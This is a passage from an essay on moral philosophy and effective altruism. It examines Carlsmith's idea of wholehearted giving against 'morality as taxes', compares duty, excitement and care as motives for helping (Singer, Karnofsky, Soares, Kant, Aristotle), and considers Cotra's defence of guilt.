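Bruder and Tanyi also had 357 people divide €100 between themselves and a UNICEF vaccination programme, and told them that one randomly chosen person's decision would be carried out. On average, participants thought morality allowed them to keep about €26. Those who believed they had earned the money, and had just listed ways to spend it, thought it reasonable overall to keep somewhat less than €60, and said they would actually keep €67.50. People who saw morality as a tax might well answer like this, but so might weak-willed people.

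Bruder and Tanyi doubt that the intuition behind the objection is common enough to support it. They were looking for a strong majority, and mention that other studies of moral intuitions have often found about 90% agreement. Their results fall well short of that, but if about half of people see more reason to refuse a sacrifice than to make it, the sacrifice is still controversial. The studies also asked only about single choices, not about building one orphanage after another, so they don't test the endless rescues that worried Carlsmith's readers.

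### Three givers with the same income

Someone who cares about strangers and wants to choose wholeheartedly still needs to know how much to give. Imagine three people who each have $60,000 a year after tax, in a world where saving a life costs $5,000. Ruth follows a 10% rule. Ana and Ben have no rule and give wholeheartedly, but they weigh a stranger's life differently. Ana will save one more person if doing so reduces what she has left to live on by less than 10%, while Ben will do so if it reduces what he has left by less than 20%.

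Ana's first $5,000 gift cuts what she lives on by 8.3%, and her second, which takes her from $55,000 to $50,000, cuts it by 9.1%. A third would cut it by exactly 10%, so she stops. Ben keeps giving until he is living on $25,000, when the next gift would cut that by 20%. The table also shows what happens if the cost of saving a life doubles.

| Giver | Gift at $5,000 per life | Lives saved | Gift at $10,000 per life | Lives saved |
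| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ruth | $6,000 | 1.2 | $6,000 | 0.6 |
| Ana | $10,000 | 2 | $0 | 0 |
| Ben | $35,000 | 7 | $10,000 | 1 |

Ben gives more than three times as much as Ana, but neither feels divided about it. Someone who would accept only cuts below 8% would give nothing and could be just as wholehearted. When the price doubles, Ben gives much less and Ana gives nothing, even though both still value a stranger's life exactly as much as before, as Carlsmith says they should.

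Carlsmith could reply that Ana hasn't really taken in what a stranger's death means, and he may be right. But he gives no argument that everyone who did take it in would settle on Ben's percentage, or on any other single percentage. Ruth's rule at least spares her from reopening the question at every river, and she could follow it wholeheartedly.

### Carlsmith's reasons for caution

Carlsmith thinks the abstract arguments for very demanding behaviour are strong, but he doesn't want people to make extreme sacrifices as soon as one of them seems convincing. Their hesitation may be sensible for reasons they can't put into words. He mentions burnout, and the uncertainty people should feel about large, irreversible sacrifices whose effects they only partly understand. These are reasons for Ben to give less than his percentage suggests, though they would be much weaker if he were tireless and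 well informed. Even then, he would have a reason to stop somewhere if he also cared about other things.

Carlsmith also worries that people who already feel guilty will use arguments like his to coerce themselves. Many people who try to do good have reached an uneasy peace with how much they do, and he thinks they may reasonably want to protect it. If Ana decided that a wholehearted person would give as much as Ben, wholeheartedness could become one more standard she fails to meet.

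Carlsmith warns against deciding in advance which sacrifices are worth it and then looking for a way to imagine them that confirms the answer. He suggests that people who decide against a costly act should at least explore whether they can make that choice wholeheartedly too.

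## Duty, excitement and care as motives for helping

Someone who has decided how much to give still needs a reason to keep giving it ten years later. Effective altruists were debating what that reason should be well before Carlsmith published *Wholehearted choices and "morality as taxes"* in December 2020, and he notes there that several of them already avoided Singer's language of obligation. The debate was mostly between obligatory altruism, the view that we should help others effectively because morality requires it, and excited altruism, the view that being able to help others a great deal is a welcome opportunity rather than chiefly a duty.

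### Singer's duty and Karnofsky's excitement

Singer is the best-known defender of obligatory altruism. In *The Most Good You Can Do* (2015), he quotes Sidgwick's maxim that each of us is "morally bound" to regard anyone else's good as much as our own, unless it is smaller or harder for us to know or bring about. People can accept this by reasoning, even if they feel little for strangers. Celso, an effective altruist in the book, says he is "more moved by arguments than by empathy".

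Duty also explains why people get angry when somebody fails to help. *Getting Good* (Levov, 2026), an essay on effective altruism for The Point magazine, retells a case that Singer has discussed. In 2007 a ten-year-old boy in Wigan, England, drowned in a pond after trying to save his sister, while two police officers stayed on the bank. The police force said the officers had acted correctly, but the boy's stepfather couldn't understand why they hadn't gone in, and it would be grotesque to tell him that they had missed an exciting opportunity.

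A strong sense of duty doesn't have to feel like a tax. As a small child, Julia Wise realised that other people lacked things they needed, and she has since seen every dollar she spends as taken from someone who needs it more. Singer compares her to Ambrose, a fourth-century archbishop of Milan, who told donors that they were only giving the poor what the poor already owned. For someone who thinks this way, a moral claim on their money doesn't intrude on a personal domain, because they never regarded the money as securely their own.

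Levov's first reaction to the pond argument was much more like the one that worries Carlsmith. When he heard it at a talk, he thought of so many objections that he stopped following the speaker. Afterwards he made "a determined effort to forget the parable", but a few months later it began to bother him.

Holden Karnofsky, who had left finance to start GiveWell with a colleague, defended excitement as a motive in *Excited altruism*, an August 2013 post on GiveWell's blog. He wrote that doing as much good as possible was effective altruists' passion, in reply to critics who worried that they were suppressing their passions to follow calculations. He found a cause more exciting when he learned that it was important and that few people were working on it, and he lost interest if he thought he could do more good elsewhere. He denied having sacrificed anything, since he enjoyed GiveWell more than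 finance and the pay cut had barely affected how he lived.

Many donors are less lucky. Someone who gives away a third of their salary and keeps working the same dull job has given something up, and one of Karnofsky's readers warned that denying this could discourage such people.

Another reader, Uri Katz, asked what Karnofsky would do if he woke up with a passion for helping in a soup kitchen and very little for GiveWell, assuming that passion made no difference to his productivity. Karnofsky found such a transformation hard to imagine, but said he would face a tough decision and might well choose the soup kitchen. According to *Excited vs. obligatory altruism*, a topic page on the EA Forum, Singer later asked in his book why the decision would be tough at all if Karnofsky simply followed his excitement. Singer's answer was that reason was also playing a role, "as it should".

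Singer is right that something besides excitement must be holding Karnofsky back, but it could be care rather than duty. A man can be bored by his tenth night in a hospital chair and still not want to be anywhere else while his wife is ill. Karnofsky might likewise still care about the people GiveWell helps after the work stops exciting him.

Nobody has good figures on how many effective altruists hold each view. In an informal 2015 Facebook poll cited on the topic page, 57% of 68 respondents saw effective altruism primarily as an obligation and 43% primarily as an opportunity. Even a random sample of that size would have a margin of error of about twelve percentage points, and people who answer polls in a Facebook group are not a random sample of the movement. Respondents also gave only one primary view, though a person can hold both or neither.

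### Soares and the bomb

Nate Soares, in *Altruistic Motivations* (2015), rejects both duty and excitement as motives for helping. Soares, who has also written a series of posts on replacing guilt, thinks that guilt and shame are poor motivators and that self-imposed obligations often do harm. He also finds the talk of exciting opportunities disturbing. To show why, he imagines a stranger telling you the great news that a mad scientist has built a bomb that will destroy Tokyo, and that you have a wonderful opportunity to disarm it by wiring the scientist $500.

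Soares argues that if a few thousand dollars can save a life, a great deal has already gone wrong. He adds that he saves lives for the sake of the people who live them, not to increase a tally. This is awkward for Karnofsky, who compared his work to a basketball game that a tired player finishes because it brings rewards such as pride. That pride is about the player, while Soares wants the altruist to think of the people in Tokyo.

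One reader who liked the language of opportunity had a good answer. They had always known that the world contained terrible suffering ("I already knew about the bomb"), but had shut the feeling away because they thought they could do nothing about it. They were excited to discover that they could help. Another reader thought effective altruism surprises people by showing how cheaply they could prevent so many deaths, which is hard to be excited by. Both reactions make sense, depending on what the person believed beforehand.

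Soares tells people to drop their obligations and do what they want, rather than appealing to duty or excitement. If they then find that living only for themselves feels hollow, or that they care about other people, they can join those already trying to help.

Carlsmith's wholehearted choice is close to this. Both writers want people to help because they care about those in need, and neither expects them to be cheerful about it. But Soares says that we live in a world without any external obligations, and Carlsmith takes no position on that in his essay. In *On sincerity*, Carlsmith says he finds the idea of an objective moral authority implausible, but he doesn't sound relieved about it. He imagines asking an atheist called Bob whether Bob would want to serve a just and worthy God if one turned out to exist. Carlsmith says that he himself would want to.

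### Whether a motive can settle what is true

The first commenter on Soares's post said it blurred two questions: whether we have obligations to other people, and which way of thinking about altruism is most productive or easiest to live with. Guilt may be a poor motivator, but that doesn't affect whether people have a duty to give. People who say we ought to help usually say so because they believe it, not because they think it will encourage anyone.

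People's beliefs about whether helping is a duty don't always match what motivates them to help. Someone may believe that helping is a duty and yet do it mostly because they find it exciting. The EA Forum page gives Brian Tomasik as an example of the reverse. He is an effective altruist who finds a sense of duty deeply motivating but thinks there is ultimately no reason to be altruistic beyond personal inclination. Even Singer, who argues that helping is a duty, observes that effective altruists "don't see a lot of point in feeling guilty".

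The commenter's objection is serious for Soares, who moves from the harm that guilt does to the claim that there are no obligations, without arguing for that claim. Carlsmith mostly avoids the objection, since he is describing how moral choices feel. Still, a person's attitude affects how well they can think about what they owe. In *On sincerity*, Carlsmith invites readers to ask themselves whether they should be vegan, and to notice whether they are really asking. A meat-eater may tense up because a yes would mean giving up meat, and a vegan because a no would make years of sacrifice look pointless. Either reaction makes it harder to find the answer. If wholehearted people are less afraid of what they will find, they may reason better about their duties, though this doesn't tell us what those duties are.

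### When care lapses

People can't always rely on caring to motivate them to help. In the *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), Immanuel Kant imagines a philanthropist who can still help others but whose own sorrows have extinguished all his sympathy for them. Kant says that if he tears himself out of this numbness and helps purely from duty, his action has genuine moral worth for the first time. When he used to help out of sympathy, he deserved praise and encouragement, but his feelings only happened to lead him to the right act.

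A woman who gives every month to a malaria charity might read its emails after her husband dies and feel nothing. An excited altruist can't tell her to follow her excitement, because she has none. If she gives from duty, she can leave the monthly payment running. Some people rarely feel excitement even without a bereavement. In the EA Forum post *doing good is not a mission*, a writer who agrees with the movement's basic principles reports very rarely feeling a "fiery drive" for it.

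A wholehearted giver can leave it running too, if caring about something means more than having a feeling about it today. The widow may know that these children's lives matter to her, and that she would feel it if she weren't worn out by grief. If she could press a button to bring her concern back, she would. Carlsmith says something similar about people who act against their better judgment but sincerely regret it, and who would press a button to strengthen their will. He thinks this willingness preserves some of their sincerity, perhaps most of it.

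But during those months she is acting on a belief about what she values, with little feeling behind it, and she may find this hard to distinguish from acting out of duty in Kant's sense. The difference would matter if her concern never came back. Kant would say that she still had the same duty to help, while Carlsmith would have to ask whether she was still falling short of her deepest values or whether those values had changed. She might not be able to tell which.

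Aristotle had a less flattering view of people who have to force themselves. In the *Nicomachean Ethics* he contrasts the self-controlled person, who does the right thing despite wanting to do something else, with the virtuous person, who has no such desire to overcome. He says nobody would call a man generous who didn't enjoy acting generously. Priya, another of the effective altruists in Singer's book, sounds self-controlled. She gives 5% of her income, but says her default setting is "Me First" and that it's a constant struggle not to let this override every decision.

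Carlsmith's wholehearted person is more like Aristotle's virtuous one, and both can grieve over what they give up. Aristotle thought that a brave man would find death more painful the better his life was, since he had more to lose, but would face it anyway. Priya fits neither of Carlsmith's two attitudes very well. She believes in the giving, so she isn't paying for a purpose she doesn't share, but she isn't wholehearted either, because she has to fight her own impulses to give. Aristotle also thought that people become generous by practising generosity, so someone who starts out like her may not have to struggle forever.

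In *The Metaphysics of Morals* (1797), Kant says that we have a duty to cultivate sympathy, and so should not avoid sickrooms, debtors' prisons or the places where the poor live. A walker who followed this advice would go and see what was happening at the river. Carlsmith's worry about self-deception therefore applies much less to someone who thinks they have a duty to look than to someone who resents their duties.

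A sense of duty can also lead people to act wrongly where care would not. Carlsmith discusses Mark Twain's Huck Finn, who helps Jim escape slavery because he sympathizes with him, even though he believes it is wrong. If Huck had done what he took to be his duty, he would have turned Jim in. Duty is a good substitute for care only in people whose beliefs about their duties are roughly right.

### When someone never cared

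Grief numbed the concern that Kant's philanthropist felt for strangers, but some people feel no such concern to begin with. Carlsmith discusses them in *On sincerity*. By sincerity he means, as a first approximation, actually trying to do what you have most reason to do, and he associates it with harmony among a person's motives. He jokes about someone torn between wanting staples and wanting paperclips, whose two sides talk it out and agree to pursue both. This kind of agreement doesn't depend on what the two sides want. Carlsmith accepts that egoists and sadists could reach one too, and that they can, in a sense, be sincere.

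Some people who doubt that objective moral truths exist hope that real sadists would change if they were better informed or less internally divided. Carlsmith thinks this hope "rings a bit wishful". Even if these sadists would change, that would only be a fortunate fact about the sadists who happen to exist.

Carlsmith also distinguishes two meanings of "should", which philosophers call internalist and externalist. In the internalist sense, what you should do always fits your deepest values once you have reflected on them. In the externalist sense, it could remain alien to everything you love however long you thought about it. Carlsmith prefers the internalist sense and usually has it in mind.

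Suppose a manager named Victor enjoys humiliating his staff. He understands exactly what it does to them, has thought about it for years and is at peace with it. In the internalist sense of "should", it may be false that Victor should stop. In the externalist sense, he should stop regardless of what he wants, but if he accepted this, he would experience it as a tax. A standard that applies to everyone will apply to some people who don't care about what it protects, and to them it will always seem to come from outside.

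Victor's colleagues, who care about his staff, can still get him fired without convincing him that he has made a mistake. But to say that he is wrong, and not just that they oppose him, they need the externalist "should". As the first commenter pointed out, Soares's advice to do what you want doesn't help here, because sadists could follow it too. The commenter added that if there are no moral facts, "do what you want" is no more correct than "do what helps others the most".

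Carlsmith describes a milder and more common case, in which people discussing the drowning child thought experiment sometimes say cheerfully that they know they are doing wrong by not giving, but that they're just selfish. They would never use that tone about a wrong they took seriously. Carlsmith suspects that some of them don't mean it. Others may be referring to an external standard that they feel no loyalty to, like taxpayers who acknowledge the law but have stopped paying. He compares the cheerful tone to what the economist Bryan Caplan calls a missing mood, the absence of a feeling you would expect from someone who meant what they said.

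### Cotra's defence of guilt

Ajeya Cotra, an effective altruist, argues in *The missing mood about EA guilt* that the advice against guilt leaves something out. She says that many people in her circle in the San Francisco Bay Area consider guilt miserable, damaging and useless even for altruistic ends. She agrees that constant self-reproach can be a kind of narcissism, and that it can get in the way of creativity and courage, which often achieve more than self-sacrifice. But she works well over forty hours a week out of moral obligation, and thinks she would otherwise have chosen a much easier life. Guilt has caused some of her most painful experiences, yet she would not want to become someone who didn't feel it.

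She then points out that hardly anyone opposes guilt in general. People who advise altruists against it would still want a man to feel guilty for hitting his children, cheating on his wife or stealing billions from the customers of his crypto exchange, and would want a kleptomaniac to constantly guard against the urge to steal. Nobody in these examples needs to get in touch with their true values before stopping.

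So the advice must assume that choosing a career or a donation to do the most good is not a real moral choice of this kind. Cotra thinks its supporters should say so openly, as Caplan does. Caplan contrasts a "Catholic" morality, which sets extremely high standards and enforces them loosely, with a "Protestant" one, which sets moderate standards and enforces them strictly, and he thinks the Protestant one is plainly correct. Cotra has never heard an effective altruist say this so bluntly. She writes that for many of them, the call to help strangers felt like a commandment from God.

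Telling these people that they wouldn't expect as much of anyone else doesn't help. Nobody has to become a soldier or foster a troubled child, but those who take on such responsibilities can reasonably feel guilty when they fail at them. Cotra compares the advice to telling a Catholic priest, who is ashamed of lusting after a stranger, to listen with an open mind to both the part of him that wants sex and the part that wants to keep his vow. This leaves out God, whom the priest believes he has to answer to. A friend could support him in his vow, or argue that Catholicism is false and he should leave the priesthood. Likewise, Cotra says, an honest argument against altruists' guilt has to show that their moral outlook is mistaken. She suspects that it may be mistaken in some deep way, but expects that whatever replaced it would have a place for guilt too.

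A defender of wholehearted choice can reject the assumption that Cotra finds in the advice. Most parents who never hit their children refrain out of love, not to avoid guilt, and would feel guilty only if they did something terrible. Giving could be a serious moral choice in the same way, with care as the everyday motive and guilt reserved for real failures. Cotra could reply that most people don't love distant strangers as they love their children, so as givers they are more like the kleptomaniac.

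The example of the priest is a weaker objection to Carlsmith's view than to the advice Cotra has in mind. An altruist who consults only their own feelings overlooks the stranger who needs help, whereas Carlsmith's walker thinks first about the man in the river. Cotra quotes Carlsmith as saying that parts of effective altruism want to act "with the righteousness of a True Church", so he understands the seriousness she is defending.

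Some of the disagreement may also be about what to call the feeling. One of Cotra's readers said they wouldn't want to lose their sorrow at the state of the world, but guilt had never made them better. This sorrow sounds like the regret Carlsmith felt about the forest walk. Guilt doesn't always involve self-blame. Michael Zhao, in *Guilt without Perceived Wrongdoing*, describes Darin Strauss, who at eighteen killed a classmate when her bicycle swerved in front of his car. The police found that he wasn't at fault and he didn't blame himself, yet he felt guilty for decades because he had killed someone. But Cotra is mainly defending the guilt people feel when they fall short of what they believe is right, and neither sorrow nor regret can replace that guilt.

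Whether guilt makes people do more good is a factual question, and both sides answer it largely from experience. Cotra is sure that guilt helps her. She also doubts that Oskar Schindler, who saved Jews from the Nazis, or John Woolman, a Quaker who campaigned against slavery, would have done more if they had reproached themselves less. Another reader thought the difference was mostly temperament, and recalled William James's suggestion that "sick souls" and "healthy minds" might need different religions. If so, Carlsmith may be describing what works for people like him. He does say that he is only reporting how the forest case strikes him.

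Cotra's demand for an argument about what is true is harder to meet. Carlsmith leaves open whether morality binds people from outside, so he can't promise anyone that they have nothing to feel guilty about. Suppose Ana gives $10,000 a year and feels no guilt about stopping there. If Singer's strong principle is true, she is doing wrong every year, however clearly she has thought about the strangers she doesn't save. Someone who wanted to show that she isn't would have to show that the principle is false.
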